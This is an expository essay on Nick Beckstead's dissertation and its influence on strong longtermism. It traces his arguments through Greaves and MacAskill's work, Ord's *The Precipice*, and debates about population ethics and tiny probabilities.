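# Nick Beckstead's influence on strong longtermism and the philosophy of existential risk

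## What Beckstead's 2013 dissertation argued

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. Strong longtermism is the bolder view that what matters most about anything we do now is how it affects the far future. The philosopher Nick Beckstead defended something close to strong longtermism in his Rutgers University dissertation, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013). He was already active in effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and time. By July 2013, when Luke Muehlhauser interviewed him about the dissertation in *Nick Beckstead on the Importance of the Far Future*, he had been director of research at the charity-pledge group Giving What We Can and had just become a research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

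Beckstead started from an idea that two other philosophers had made vivid. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thought most people see the bigger difference between peace and the first war, but he considered the difference between the two wars far bigger. Civilization is only a few thousand years old and the Earth may stay habitable for another billion, so the second war would prevent nearly all of the history that humanity could otherwise have.

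Nick Bostrom, the founder of the Future of Humanity Institute, reached a similar conclusion by a different argument in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). He argued that each year's delay in settling space prevents an enormous number of possible lives, but extinction would prevent all of them. By his figures, a utilitarian should accept a delay of more than ten million years to cut the risk by one percentage point. Bostrom had also defined an existential catastrophe as human extinction or another permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, and an existential risk as a risk of such a catastrophe.

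Beckstead searched the literature in philosophy and economics for a thorough test of this reasoning and found little. So he set out to identify and defend the moral assumptions it depends on. He also widened the conclusion from avoiding extinction to improving the whole course of the future.

### The rough future-shaping argument

Beckstead argues that, from a global perspective, what matters most is doing what is best for the general "trajectory" of our descendants over the coming millions, billions and trillions of years. By trajectory he means the broad course of the world's development, which he pictures as graphs of wealth, technology, well-being and so on over time. "Descendants" covers any valuable successors, human or not. He qualifies the thesis with "in expectation" because nobody knows how things will turn out. The expected value of an action is the sum of the values of its possible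 outcomes, each multiplied by its probability.

What he calls the "rough future-shaping argument" has five steps:

1. Humanity may survive for millions, billions or trillions of years.
2. If so, the expected value of the future is astronomically great.
3. Humanity could do some things that would shift the trajectory, in expectation, by an amount that is not ridiculously small.
4. If the future is worth that much and humanity can shift it that far, then the trajectory is what matters most.
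5. So the trajectory is what matters most.

The bar in the third step is low. Making the future one millionth better, in expectation, would clear it.

Beckstead hedged his bold thesis heavily. "I don't have great confidence in my thesis," he writes on the third page. He wanted readers to come away thinking that it could well be true and that most thoughtful people give it too little credence. In the thesis, "important" and "best" refer only to good and bad consequences for the world. He leaves open how much the present generation must sacrifice, whose responsibility the future is, and how its claims compare with those of justice. He also does not advise everyone to think about the far future all day. Altruists may do more good by following simple rules, just as a financial trader may earn more that way than by calculating the expected return on every trade.

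### Four assumptions

To argue from the future's length to its value, Beckstead asks the reader to imagine a computer program that takes in a possible history of the world, divides it into long periods (100 years, for example, or 1,000), scores each period, and computes the value of the whole from the scores. He accepts that the divisions are arbitrary because he wants a workable approximation rather than a final theory of value. Four assumptions then allow the program to more or less add up the scores.

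The first, which he calls Additionality, is that a period in which people exist, live well and run a decent society is better than one in which nothing of value happens. This rules out strict person-affecting views, on which creating a happy person is not good in itself. He accepts Additionality because he thinks the program should rate a period by what happens in it. If the good things happening now make this century better than a blank one, similar things should do the same for a later century.

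The argument relies most on Period Independence, the claim that how much a period adds to the value of history does not depend on what happens in other periods. Earlier periods cause later ones, but the claim is only about value. It rules out the idea that good centuries count for less once there have been enough of them. It also rules out judging history by its average value or by whether it is getting better, in the way that some philosophers think a life that improves is better than one that declines.

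Beckstead supports the principle with a case he calls "Our Surprising History". World leaders commission a study of an asteroid deflection system and decide that it is well worth the money, mainly for the sake of future generations. Scientists then discover that people who now live in an unreachable region of spacetime planted life on Earth, and that a great many of these people had wonderful lives in the past. The leaders conclude that the system matters much less than they had thought, because the universe already contains so much value. Almost nobody would reason this way about a real asteroid, but the reasoning would be correct if additional good lives had diminishing value. Beckstead told Muehlhauser that this was probably his most important test case for the principle.

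Beckstead's case is weaker against people who care about the shape of history, such as its peaks or its progress, rather than its total value. He mostly argues that this disagreement makes little practical difference, because if the best of human achievement lies ahead, these people also have reason to prevent extinction.

Temporal Impartiality is the assumption that a period's value does not depend on when it occurs. It rules out the practice, common among economists, of giving benefits less weight simply because they come later. Suppose someone buries broken glass in a forest, and a child steps on it either 10 or 110 years from now. At a discount rate of 5% a year, the earlier injury counts as more than a hundred times worse than an identical later one. Some economists reply that without discounting we would have to spend far too much on future generations. Beckstead answers that this gives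 us reason to doubt that people must always do what is best, but no reason to think that the later injury hurts less.

Under the last assumption, Risk Neutrality, the value of an uncertain prospect equals its expected value. Without it, a critic could dismiss any given project by saying that it will almost certainly make no difference to humanity's long-term future. Beckstead concedes that any given project probably won't make a difference, so he needs the assumption. He offers little other support for it at this stage, and it is the weakest of the four because it leads to strange results when tiny probabilities are combined with enormous or infinite values.

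Beckstead shows that someone can accept Additionality, Period Independence and Temporal Impartiality without accepting total utilitarianism or what Parfit named the Repugnant Conclusion, the claim that some vast population with lives barely worth living would be better than ten billion people with excellent lives. They can avoid that conclusion by holding that a life adds value only above some threshold of well-being, or that no number of slight goods ever adds up to a great one. But they can't avoid it by holding that extra periods of flourishing count for less and less, because Beckstead's assumptions rule that out.

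### The calculation

The numbers in the dissertation are deliberately cautious. Beckstead argues that it would be overconfident to put the chance of humanity or its successors lasting a billion years below 1%. If they do last that long, he gives at least another 1% to their settling other star systems and surviving for about 100 trillion years, until the last stars burn out. So:

1% × 1% × 100 trillion years = 10 billion expected years.

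(Page 58 has "10 trillion" where it should have 100 trillion, but page 67 has the correct figure.) Ten billion years is 100 million centuries. If those centuries go as well on average as the present one, the expected value of the future is at least 100 million times the value of everything that happened in the last hundred years.

Reducing the risk of an existential catastrophe by one in a million adds a millionth of 10 billion years, which is 10,000 expected years, or 100 centuries. Beckstead compares this with a worldwide success that makes the present century go twice as well as it otherwise would. That success is worth one extra century, so the reduction in risk is a hundred times better. He thinks humanity could achieve a reduction of that size, since it has already tracked most of the large asteroids near Earth, cut its nuclear arsenals and set up disease surveillance. Speeding up progress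 is worth less in itself, because it could bring the future forward by a few decades at best.

Nearly all of the expected 10 billion years come from the one-in-10,000 chance of settling the stars. Without that chance, the 1% chance of a billion years on Earth gives an expected future of only 10 million years. A one-in-a-million reduction in risk then adds 10 expected years, which is a tenth as much good as doubling the goodness of this century. Haydn Belfield (2021), in *Response to Torres' 'The Case Against Longtermism'*, wrote that the case for longtermism holds even if humanity never leaves Earth, because trillions of people would still be to come. He may be right, but on Beckstead's cautious figures, reducing risk on an Earth-bound future does more good than doubling the goodness of this century only if the reduction is larger than one in 100,000. Beckstead believed that the true chance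 of lasting a billion years was higher than 1%, and his calculation counts only how long civilization lasts, not how many more people might live in it at once.

### Two objections from population ethics

Beckstead expected the most serious resistance to come from people who deny that future lives count in this way. Before answering them, he spent a chapter arguing that moral intuitions are unreliable, especially about large numbers, small probabilities and victims nobody can identify. He therefore did not reject a theory over one bad result, and tested each rival against a range of cases. He later told Muehlhauser that the chapter was lopsided because he had catalogued the ways intuition fails and neglected the ways correcting it with theory could fail.

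Beckstead's main objection to person-affecting views is what they imply about extinction. On a strict version, nothing bad happens if everyone freely decides to have no children and everyone alive ends up slightly better off. Many people who hold such views also think it is bad to create a miserable child, so they count bad future lives but not good ones. This implies that a future in which nearly everyone flourishes and a few suffer terribly is worse than no future at all. Moderate versions give possible people some weight, but less than other people. Beckstead replies that these versions imply it can be better to let a disease strike a larger number of future people than a smaller number of people now, and that even a weight of 1% would leave the far future very important. The second reply is weaker than it looks, because at 1% the 100 extra centuries count as one, and the one-in-a-million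 reduction only ties with doubling the goodness of the present century. He also admits to a problem with his own view. If a philanthropist can either restore the sight of ten blind people or pay for ten extra children to be born into good lives, his view seems to favour the births, which few people will believe.

The other objection is that flourishing has diminishing value, perhaps up to a cap, so that after enough good periods another one hardly matters. Beckstead took the capped version from his supervisor, Larry Temkin, who does not apply it to future generations. The objection works only if value diminishes at the right time. If value starts to diminish only after trillions of years, the argument survives. If it has already sunk to 1% of its old level, the value of everything anyone can do has shrunk by the same factor, and the ranking of options stays the same. A cap low enough to matter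 also has absurd results. If people 100 trillion years from now found that they could flourish for another 10⁸⁰ years, doing so would be worth next to nothing. Beckstead grants that saving a last colony does *feel* less important after 100 trillion good years than after one billion. He suspects this feeling comes from a known bias, seen in an experiment where people preferred saving 4,500 refugees in a camp of 11,000 to saving 4,500 in a camp of 250,000. He more or less says that it is a guess whether the same bias is at work in the colony case.

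### Ripple effects, and the passage on rich and poor countries

The comparison so far has left out the indirect effects of ordinary good deeds. Suppose someone cures a child's blindness. The proximate benefit, meaning the fairly short-run and predictable one, is that the child can see. But the child also grows up more productive, the parents have more free time, the school saves money, and each of these changes affects other people in turn. Beckstead calls these indirect consequences ripple effects. They may only speed the world along its existing path, or they may permanently change that path, which he calls a trajectory change. He counts preventing an existential catastrophe as the extreme case of a trajectory change.

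The speed of development alone could matter a lot if it changes the risk of extinction. Beckstead supposes that over the next century there is a 1% chance of war between major nuclear powers, a 1% chance that such a war turns into a major nuclear one, and a 1% chance that this kills everyone. If getting through the period one year faster lowers the risk of war by 1%, then the risk of extinction falls by one in 100 million, and humanity gains 100 expected years. He calls the estimate speculative and is open to someone else finding that faster development shortens humanity's expected future by 100 years, but he doubts that the effects cancel out.

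This is why Beckstead takes no side on whether "broad" efforts such as better education or "targeted" ones such as asteroid deflection do more for the far future. If the best efforts are broad, his thesis may change less in practice than it first appears. In the interview, Muehlhauser gave the example of curing iodine deficiency in India, which might produce thousands of extra first-rate thinkers two generations later, though he didn't think this likely.

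The most controversial lines in the dissertation come from this discussion. Beckstead gives two examples of how ripple effects might change ordinary priorities. First, he had come to see the suffering of factory-farmed animals as less important, relative to other things, than he used to. Second, he writes that by ordinary humanitarian standards, saving a life matters about equally wherever it is. But because rich countries produce more innovation and have more productive workers, it seemed more plausible to him that "saving a life in a rich country is substantially more important" than saving one in a poor country, "other things being equal". He returns to this second example, more briefly, on page 72.

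Émile Torres, a leading critic of longtermism and former visiting scholar at a Cambridge centre for existential risk research, made the passage notorious. Torres quoted it at length in *The Dangerous Ideas of "Longtermism" and "Existential Risk"* (Current Affairs, 2021) and objected that many poor countries are poor because of colonialism and exploitation. Torres added that critics might say the passage supports white supremacy in the legal scholar Frances Lee Ansley's sense, which covers a social and economic system and not only conscious racism. A 2022 essay in Salon described the whole dissertation as one of the founding documents of "radical longtermism".

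Belfield, defending longtermism against an earlier essay by Torres, wrote that it does not commit anyone to giving money to people who are rich today. Other defenders pointed out that Beckstead was comparing side effects, not the worth of persons, and that "other things being equal" sets aside the largest practical difference, which is that saving a life costs far less in a poor country. They said he knew this and, as a graduate student, was giving a tenth of his stipend to charities that fight global poverty. Some admirers still thought the dissertation should have mentioned the difference in cost. Torres remained unconvinced and, in *A Harmful Idea*, went line by line through a defence by Avital Balwit, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, and judged that it got "almost everything wrong".

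The defenders are right that the passage does not recommend moving aid from poor countries to rich ones. That recommendation would require showing that the ripple effects of saving a life are greater in a rich country by a larger factor than the cost is, and Beckstead estimates neither. But the claim is still not harmless, because it ranks whom it is better to save by their productivity, and the ranking follows from his method if his factual assumptions are true. He spends two sentences on those assumptions and gives no evidence for them. He also assumes that the ripple effects of innovation are good for the far future, yet sixty pages later he allows that faster development might shorten humanity's expected future, which could reverse the ranking.

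### Who read the drafts

The acknowledgements suggest that influence ran both ways between Beckstead and later authors. Beckstead thanks Will MacAskill and Toby Ord, Oxford philosophers and founders of effective altruism, MacAskill for reading "every single chapter" and Ord for comments. Bostrom gave extensive feedback on a few key chapters and, at an early stage, on the plan of the project. Parfit also commented. When MacAskill and Ord later published arguments like Beckstead's, they were partly returning to a text they had helped improve, and all three had learned from Parfit and Bostrom.

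## How the argument became strong longtermism

In 2019 Beckstead published a short version of his case, "A Brief Argument for the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future", as a chapter in *Effective Altruism: Philosophical Issues*. Theron Pummer, who had given Beckstead written feedback on his dissertation, edited the book with Hilary Greaves. Greaves directed the Global Priorities Institute, an Oxford centre for research on how to do the most good. That September she and MacAskill released the first draft of a paper on the same theme.

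In that draft of *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill named two forerunners, Bostrom and Beckstead. They quoted Beckstead's main thesis in a footnote and wrote that he had reached a conclusion like Bostrom's from "a somewhat broader set of assumptions". They wanted to add to this work in four ways, by looking beyond preventing extinction and settling space, allowing for more theories of value and of choice under uncertainty, covering more kinds of decision, and arguing about what people ought to do as well as about what is best. The complaint that earlier work had dwelt on extinction and space settlement fits Bostrom better than Beckstead, who explains in one section why his argument favors focusing on trajectory changes rather than simply minimizing existential risk.

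When Greaves and MacAskill revised *The case for strong longtermism* (2021), they dropped the list. They now said that they had made the argument more rigorous, that it followed from a much broader set of views, and that their argument about what we ought to do was new. In both drafts, the passage on forerunners cites the dissertation but not the 2019 chapter. But Greaves and Tarsney, in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, later cited the dissertation, the chapter and the paper together for roughly a single thesis, so Greaves at least seems to regard them as versions of one view.

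Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025) included the paper in *Essays on Longtermism*, published by Oxford University Press. PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy, lists it and MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* as the canonical defences of longtermism. The definitions and figures below come from the 2021 draft unless the 2019 draft is mentioned.

### A more exact thesis

The 2019 draft has a simple way of showing why the far future might decide which of two actions is better. Suppose that one action makes the next century better than the other would by ΔS a year on average, and makes the rest of the future better by ΔL a year. If the next century lasts *t* years and the whole future lasts *T* years, the total difference is:

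*t* × ΔS + (*T* − *t*) × ΔL

If civilization has a 1% chance of lasting a billion years, the far future is about 100,000 times as long, in expectation, as the next century, so it decides the comparison once ΔL is more than one 100,000th of ΔS. Beckstead's cautious figures give the same threshold for an Earth-bound future, because he also assumes a 1% chance of a billion years. The shared figure may be borrowed, but it's weak evidence of borrowing because 1% is such an obvious round number.

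In 2021 Greaves and MacAskill put forward a more careful claim, which they call axiological strong longtermism. "Axiological" means that the claim is about how good our options are, not about what anyone ought to do. It covers the most important decisions that people face today, and it has two parts:

1. Every option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future.
2. Every option that is close to the best overall does much more good in the far future than in the near future.

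Greaves and MacAskill define the far future as everything after some surprisingly distant date, such as 100 years from now. They measure benefits against wasting the money or time, and they judge options by the information available when someone chooses, not by how things turn out.

To establish both parts, they use a test called the benefit ratio. A decision passes if the greatest far-future benefit available without net harm in the near future is many times the greatest near-future benefit available. Suppose the greatest near-future benefit is 1 unit and the greatest far-future benefit that meets this condition is 100. An option that does at least 90% as much good as the best one must then be worth at least 90 units overall. At most 1 of those units can come from the near future, so at least 89 must come from the far future.

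The condition about harm matters for the first part of the thesis. Suppose there were also a scheme that did 10,000 units of good for the far future but 9,950 units of harm to people now. It would be worth only 50 units overall, yet it would be by far the best option for the far future, and the best option overall would do the far future much less good. Greaves and MacAskill therefore prove the first part only after removing options that do net harm in the near future.

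### Bednets and asteroids

Greaves and MacAskill base the near-future side of the ratio on insecticide-treated bednets, which protect people from malaria and save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. They accept that something else might do better, but they think even a much higher figure would leave the argument largely intact.

The other side depends on how many people are still to come. Their main estimate is 10²⁴, and they think any reasonable estimate is at least that high. Their low estimate, 10¹⁸, corresponds to a one-in-a-billion chance that humanity fills the solar system and no chance of anything larger. The restricted estimate, 10¹⁴, assumes that humanity stays on Earth for a million years, with 10 billion people per century. Beckstead's cautious figure of 100 million expected centuries also gives 10¹⁸ people, at 10 billion per century.

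The Spaceguard Survey, a NASA programme that began in 1996, had cost $71 million by 2012. By then it had tracked more than 90% of the near-Earth asteroids at least 1 km across, and all of those at least 10 km across in 99% of the sky. Greaves and MacAskill assume that an impact by one of the 10 km asteroids would have a 1% chance of causing extinction, and that advance warning would cut this chance by a twentieth. They estimate that the survey reduced the risk of extinction by at least 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ for every $100 spent, or one in two quadrillion. Multiplying by the number of future lives gives the expected number saved:

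| Use of $100 | If 10²⁴ lives are to come | If 10¹⁸ | If 10¹⁴ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bednets | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Spaceguard Survey, to 2012 | 500 million | 500 | 0.05 |
| Finding the remaining 10 km asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Preparing for pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |

The Spaceguard figures describe money that NASA has already spent. The row below covers what could be done now, and its returns are far lower, because the chance that an undiscovered 10 km asteroid hits the Earth in the next century is only about one in 150 million and finding the remaining ones might cost $1.2 billion. This search is still 12 times as good as bednets on the low estimate, but about 800 times worse on the restricted estimate. On the restricted estimate, pandemic work also falls slightly short of bednets, and even the original Spaceguard survey is only twice as good, rather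 than "many times" as good. So if humanity has only a million years left on Earth, the paper's case depends on its estimate for AI safety, for which Greaves and MacAskill admit there is no hard quantitative evidence.

Beckstead compared a small reduction in existential risk with a world in which the present century goes twice as well. That is a far larger benefit than bednets provide, but a donor can't use the comparison to decide where to send $100. Greaves and MacAskill's comparison with bednets is more useful for that decision, but it leaves out the ripple effects of saving lives now. They concede that, given what they have shown, handing out bednets might still be the best way to improve the far future. They think this unlikely because it would be a suspicious coincidence if the same project were best for both the near and the far future. Beckstead, who took no side between broad and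 targeted efforts, had left that possibility more open.

### Which moral assumptions the argument can do without

Greaves and MacAskill begin with a narrower moral theory than Beckstead does. They assume total utilitarianism, on which the better outcome is the one with more total well-being, and they rank options by expected value. Then they loosen these assumptions and check whether the conclusion still holds. Risk aversion seems to strengthen it, since reducing the chance of a catastrophe is a kind of insurance. Giving extra weight to the worst off makes little difference. Discounting future well-being would defeat the argument, so like Beckstead, they have to assume that it should not be discounted.

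Greaves and MacAskill differ from Beckstead most clearly over person-affecting views. While Beckstead spent a chapter arguing that such views are mistaken, they try to show that the dispute matters less than it seems, because some actions affect how well future people live rather than whether there are any. Their example is steering the development of advanced AI. The argument also applies to people who expect the future to be bad on balance, since they have strong reason to improve it, though they have no reason to prolong it.

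This widens the argument's appeal, but only for projects of that sort. Someone who thinks nothing is lost when a happy person is never born still has little reason to pay for asteroid detection for the sake of the far future. On some strict person-affecting views, futures containing different people also can't be compared, and almost anything we do to affect the far future changes who will live in it. Greaves and MacAskill dismiss those views as implausible for that reason.

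### From what is best to what we ought to do

Beckstead's thesis was about what matters from a global perspective. Greaves and MacAskill apply their thesis to particular choices: a society spending money on any cause it likes, a philanthropist named Shivani doing the same with $10,000, and a graduate named Adam choosing between development economics and AI safety research. They think Shivani's $10,000 would achieve roughly a proportional share of what a billion dollars would.

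Greaves and MacAskill also defend deontic strong longtermism, the claim that in these situations people *ought* to choose options that are close to the best for the far future. Beckstead had set this question aside. They argue that even someone who rejects utilitarianism should accept a duty to do nearly the best thing available when a great deal is at stake, no serious moral prohibition stands in the way, and the personal sacrifice is fairly small. Most people already think something like this about wartime, when a citizen may have to give up luxuries or live apart from their family. Greaves and MacAskill say that choosing where to give, or which career to follow, meets all three conditions. They do not think the argument justifies atrocities, because the prohibition on atrocities is serious and there is almost always a harmless way to do about as much long-term good.

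Heikkinen's *Strong longtermism and the challenge from anti-aggregative moral views* (2022) disputes the claim that strong longtermism is compatible with plausible anti-aggregative theories. On these theories, many small benefits to different people can't together outweigh a large benefit to one person. A donation to asteroid detection gives each future person only a minuscule chance of a better life, whereas a bednet may give a particular child a real chance of survival. Greaves and MacAskill reply that this argument proves too much, because a Briton deciding whether to fight in the Second World War could also expect to make only a tiny difference to any one other person, yet may have been obliged to fight. But they concede in a footnote that nobody in their examples passes up the chance to save many identified people, and that this might be a relevant difference. The intuition that the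 Briton should fight may also depend partly on fairness or on loyalty to one's own country, neither of which easily extends to people a million years away.

### Effects that fade or cannot be predicted

A long future supports strong longtermism only if something we do now has a lasting effect on it. Suppose the expected difference an action makes shrinks by 1% a year. Then its effects after the first century, even over an infinite future, add up to little more than half of its effects during that century. Greaves and MacAskill call the idea that effects fade this way the washing-out hypothesis, and they accept it for some decisions.

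Christian Tarsney, Greaves's co-author on *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, has worked out a version of the worry in detail. The further ahead we look, the more is at stake, but the less we can predict the effects of our actions. In his models, the case for longtermism holds up well for someone who simply maximizes expected value, but on some plausible views of the world it does so only because of tiny chances of astronomically good outcomes. PhilPapers lists his 2023 paper among the key objections to longtermism.

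Greaves and MacAskill answer with the idea of a persistent state, which they called an attractor state in 2019. This is a condition of the world that, once reached, is likely to last extremely long. If the world may soon settle into one of two such states, and one is much better than the other, then changing the odds between them has an effect that doesn't fade. Extinction is the clearest example, since humanity would almost certainly not evolve again. A society under the permanent control of an AI system might be another. Beckstead had already described lasting changes to the world's trajectory, and the idea of persistent states explains why such changes would last.

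The reply is convincing about extinction but less so about survival. Preventing extinction is worth so much only if survival also persists. At a constant extinction risk of 1% a century, humanity could expect only about 100 more centuries, or 10¹² lives at 10 billion per century. On that assumption, the Spaceguard Survey would have saved 0.0005 lives per $100, a fiftieth as many as bednets. The large estimates therefore depend on a fair chance that the risk eventually falls and stays low.

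A separate difficulty is predicting what will help the far future. Greaves and MacAskill imagine people in the Middle Ages who wanted to do so. They would probably not have thought of speeding up the scientific revolution, and might have tried to spread Christianity by force instead. We may be missing something just as important. Greaves and MacAskill respond that a decision can be reasonable given what someone knows, even if a better-informed person would decide differently. They add that a society unsure what to do could pay for research, or save its money until a good opportunity appears. A critic could defeat the argument on grounds of intractability only by showing that nothing useful can be done now and that no useful option is likely to turn up.

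This is a good reply to someone who demands certainty, but I'm not sure it would have helped the medieval longtermists, whose research would have started from the same blind spots. Greaves and MacAskill list cluelessness among the weakest points in their case, along with their cost-effectiveness figures and the problem of tiny probabilities.

### The devil at the deathbed

Beckstead gave the problem of tiny probabilities its own chapter and later turned it into an article with the Oxford philosopher Teruji Thomas, *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023). In a talk of the same title, Thomas said of Beckstead that the main ideas "are really due to him". The article opens with someone who is about to die. God gives them a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that is good for 10 years but works with a probability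 of 0.999. Next he offers 100 years with a probability of 0.999², then 1,000 years with a probability of 0.999³, and so on. Each swap multiplies the payoff by ten and lowers the chance of getting it by 0.1%.

After 50,000 swaps, the person holds a ticket for 10 to the power of 50,000 years. The chance that it works is less than one in 10²¹, and they die that night. (In the dissertation's version, Beckstead gives the chance after 10,000 swaps at 0.9999 each as 0.000045. It is really about 0.37, which would make the devil's offer look rather good.)

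There are three ways to respond:

- **Recklessness** is accepting every swap. For any sure benefit, however good, and any chance, however tiny, some finite prize is large enough to make the tiny chance better than the sure benefit.
- **Timidity** is refusing at some point. Some slight drop in the probability of a benefit is then so bad that no increase in its size could make up for it.
- **Non-transitivity** is holding that each ticket is better than the one before it, but that the last is not better than the first.

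Temkin, Beckstead's supervisor, is the best-known defender of non-transitivity in similar cases. Beckstead and Thomas mostly set it aside.

The paradox directly threatens the dissertation's argument. If value can grow without limit and uncertain prospects are worth their expected value, every swap is an improvement, so the simplest assumptions behind Beckstead's thesis lead to recklessness. Recklessness leads to what he calls fanaticism, ranking any chance of an infinite good above every finite good. Accepting timidity instead would also be a problem for the thesis, because timidity conflicts with Period Independence, the assumption he relies on most.

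He therefore writes that he has "no solution to the paradox". He recommends that we keep using our inconsistent principles, but "tastefully", since nobody knows of a consistent set that does better. This is candid and may be sensible, but taste doesn't help much in deciding whether a small reduction in existential risk is worth pursuing or is a gamble we should refuse, like the devil's next offer.

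### The costs of each answer

Beckstead and Thomas strengthen the case against timidity with a story about distant galaxies. In the version from Thomas's talk, a cosmic coin has a good chance of landing heads and a trillionth of that chance of landing on its edge. If it lands heads, some number of happy people will exist in a galaxy we can never affect. We can choose between two projects in our own galaxy. The small project creates that same number of happy people here if the coin lands on its edge. The large one creates a trillion times as many if it lands heads.

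The large project looks obviously better, since it offers a trillion times the benefit with a trillion times the probability. But if we count everyone in the universe, the small project results in the original number of people if the coin lands heads *or* on its edge, while the large project results in vastly more people, but only if it lands heads, which is very slightly less likely. On a timid theory, there must be some case like this in which the large project is not better. The people in the other galaxy affect the comparison, even though nothing we do affects them. A similar oddity arises in "Our Surprising History", where discovering good lives in the remote past made asteroid defence seem less worthwhile.

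Recklessness also has strange results. If a tiny chance of a large enough finite prize beats a sure utopia, then the same chance of an infinite prize presumably beats it too. Someone reckless only about finite prizes would normally give up on a long shot once the evidence against it became strong enough, but someone who pursues infinite value gives up only when the chance of success is exactly zero. Beckstead and Thomas call this "infinity obsession" rather than "fanaticism" because other philosophers have begun to use "fanaticism" for recklessness about finite goods as well.

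Another problem comes from gambles like the St Petersburg game, which pays 2 units with a probability of one half, 4 with a probability of a quarter, 8 with a probability of an eighth, and so on. Each possible prize adds 1 unit to the expected value, which is therefore infinite, though every prize is finite. This makes the gamble better than any result it could have. If we compare two independent copies of the game, we would rather have the first than whatever prize the second pays, which suggests that the first is better. By the same reasoning, the second is better than the first. Beckstead and Thomas show that recklessness leads to this kind of contradiction even without expected value theory, unless we give up a very natural principle about comparing gambles.

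### What this means for strong longtermism

Greaves and MacAskill use the paradox to defend their view. They compare saving a thousand lives for certain with taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble has a thousand times the expected value, but it seems at least permissible to save the thousand. They call this one of the most plausible ways their argument could fail. They then cite the 2020 version of Beckstead and Thomas's work to show the serious drawbacks of being timid. They tentatively conclude that the worry does not defeat strong longtermism.

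The same work also shows that recklessness has serious drawbacks, which Greaves and MacAskill don't weigh in their discussion. The paradox makes long-shot reasoning harder to dismiss, but it gives no positive reason to trust that reasoning.

Their other reply is better. People wear a seat belt on a 500-mile drive, or a helmet on a 35-mile bicycle ride, against a risk of death of about one in a million, and nobody calls them fanatics. Greaves and MacAskill think that a whole society can change the odds of a good long-term future by more than that. They are less sure about individuals. If $10 billion lowered the risk of extinction by one in 100,000, a proportional gift of $10,000 would lower it by one in 100 billion. (The 2021 draft has one in ten billion, which is ten times too high.)

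Some philosophers would deal with such cases by ignoring very small probabilities. Beckstead and Thomas point out that the simple version of this rule fails when every possible outcome is improbable, as in a lottery with enough tickets, because it then ignores every outcome. They construct a better version that ignores only the extreme ends of the range of outcomes, but it is still timid and has the problems of timidity.

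By contrast, according to a summary of her paper *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future*, Petra Kosonen argues that discounting small probabilities does not defeat longtermism, though she grants that it protects us from being exploited by anyone who promises a vast enough reward. Thomas also thinks longtermism may well be true without recklessness, although recklessness is especially favourable to it.

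Much depends on whether we discount small probabilities for each person separately or for the group. The chance that humanity's combined efforts prevent a catastrophe may be well above any sensible threshold, while the chance that one donor's $100 does so is far below it. If each donor is allowed to ignore their own chance, all of them are, and the catastrophe goes unprevented. This is a reason to judge the donations together, but it doesn't settle how an individual should choose when too few others are likely to give.

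## Preventing catastrophe or improving the future: the books of Ord and MacAskill

People who agree that the far future matters most can still disagree about what to do for it. Bostrom proposes a rule of thumb called Maxipok, which is to maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. Beckstead accepted much of Bostrom's reasoning about the size of the future but didn't think this rule followed from it.

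If the future is worth an enormous amount, cutting the risk of losing it by one in a thousand is worth about a thousandth of that amount. But so is anything that makes the whole future a thousandth better. Teaching the next generation slightly better values might do this, if the values lasted, even without affecting humanity's chances of survival. Preventing extinction would be a bigger achievement than slightly improving social norms, but it may be much harder, and we can't work out from the size of the future which is the better use of effort. So Beckstead proposed a more general rule of thumb, which is to produce positive trajectory changes and avoid negative ones.

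His historical examples include the rise of Christianity and the writing of the US Constitution, which could easily have gone differently and became hard to undo. Edison's light bulb is not an example, because someone else would soon have invented it. Beckstead grants that future people can usually fix the problems we leave them. The exceptions are when their values have changed so much that they no longer see a problem, or when an arrangement has become too expensive to replace, as with the QWERTY keyboard.

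The weak point is how long such changes last. Christianity is about 2,000 years old, which is two millionths of a billion years. Beckstead says he is interested in effects that persist much longer than the usual examples, but he doesn't explain much about what could make a norm or an institution last that long. He also concedes that reducing existential risk is potentially the most attractive way to shape the far future, partly because it works even if we know very little about that future. For example, people could deflect an asteroid without knowing what politics will look like in a million years.

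When Beckstead published the argument online in 2013, Bostrom replied by email that a philosopher can always make a principle more likely to be correct by weakening it, until it is reduced to "do what is best" and achieves "perfect sterility". He said that many bad trajectories already count as existential catastrophes, since humanity could get permanently stuck in a terrible state without dying out. He added that Maxipok doesn't favour direct methods such as asteroid defence over indirect ones.

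He mainly argued that the concept of existential risk is most useful if likely futures divide fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones. He mentioned the idea that many sufficiently good civilizations would eventually approach the best possible course. Beckstead agreed that this was a key question. If a civilization that survives will almost certainly end up near the best course, survival is most of what matters, but if it could end up with much less, there is a lot to gain by improving it.

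### *The Precipice*

Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) is mainly about avoiding catastrophe. In a note, Ord says that he and MacAskill coined the word "longtermism", and he credits Beckstead and Bostrom with ideas that the general outlook builds on.

The book's most distinctive claim, that humanity is passing through an unusually dangerous period, has another likely source in Parfit, who had supervised Ord's doctorate. Beckstead's dissertation quotes a 2011 passage in which Parfit says that "we live during the hinge of history" and that humanity will survive its most dangerous period if we act wisely in the next few centuries. Ord dates the start of this period to the first atomic bomb test, in July 1945. He argues that our power to destroy ourselves has grown much faster than our wisdom, and that humanity can't keep running such risks for long.

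Ord also gives more moral reasons than Beckstead, who considered only good and bad consequences. An existential catastrophe could kill everyone now alive. It would also betray the past generations who built what we have inherited, and running such risks shows that humanity as a whole lacks prudence. If there is no other intelligent life, the loss might matter on a cosmic scale. Ord does not think his readers have to be longtermists. He writes that "there is already a strong moral case just from the immediate effects" (quoted on the EA Forum's *The Precipice* page).

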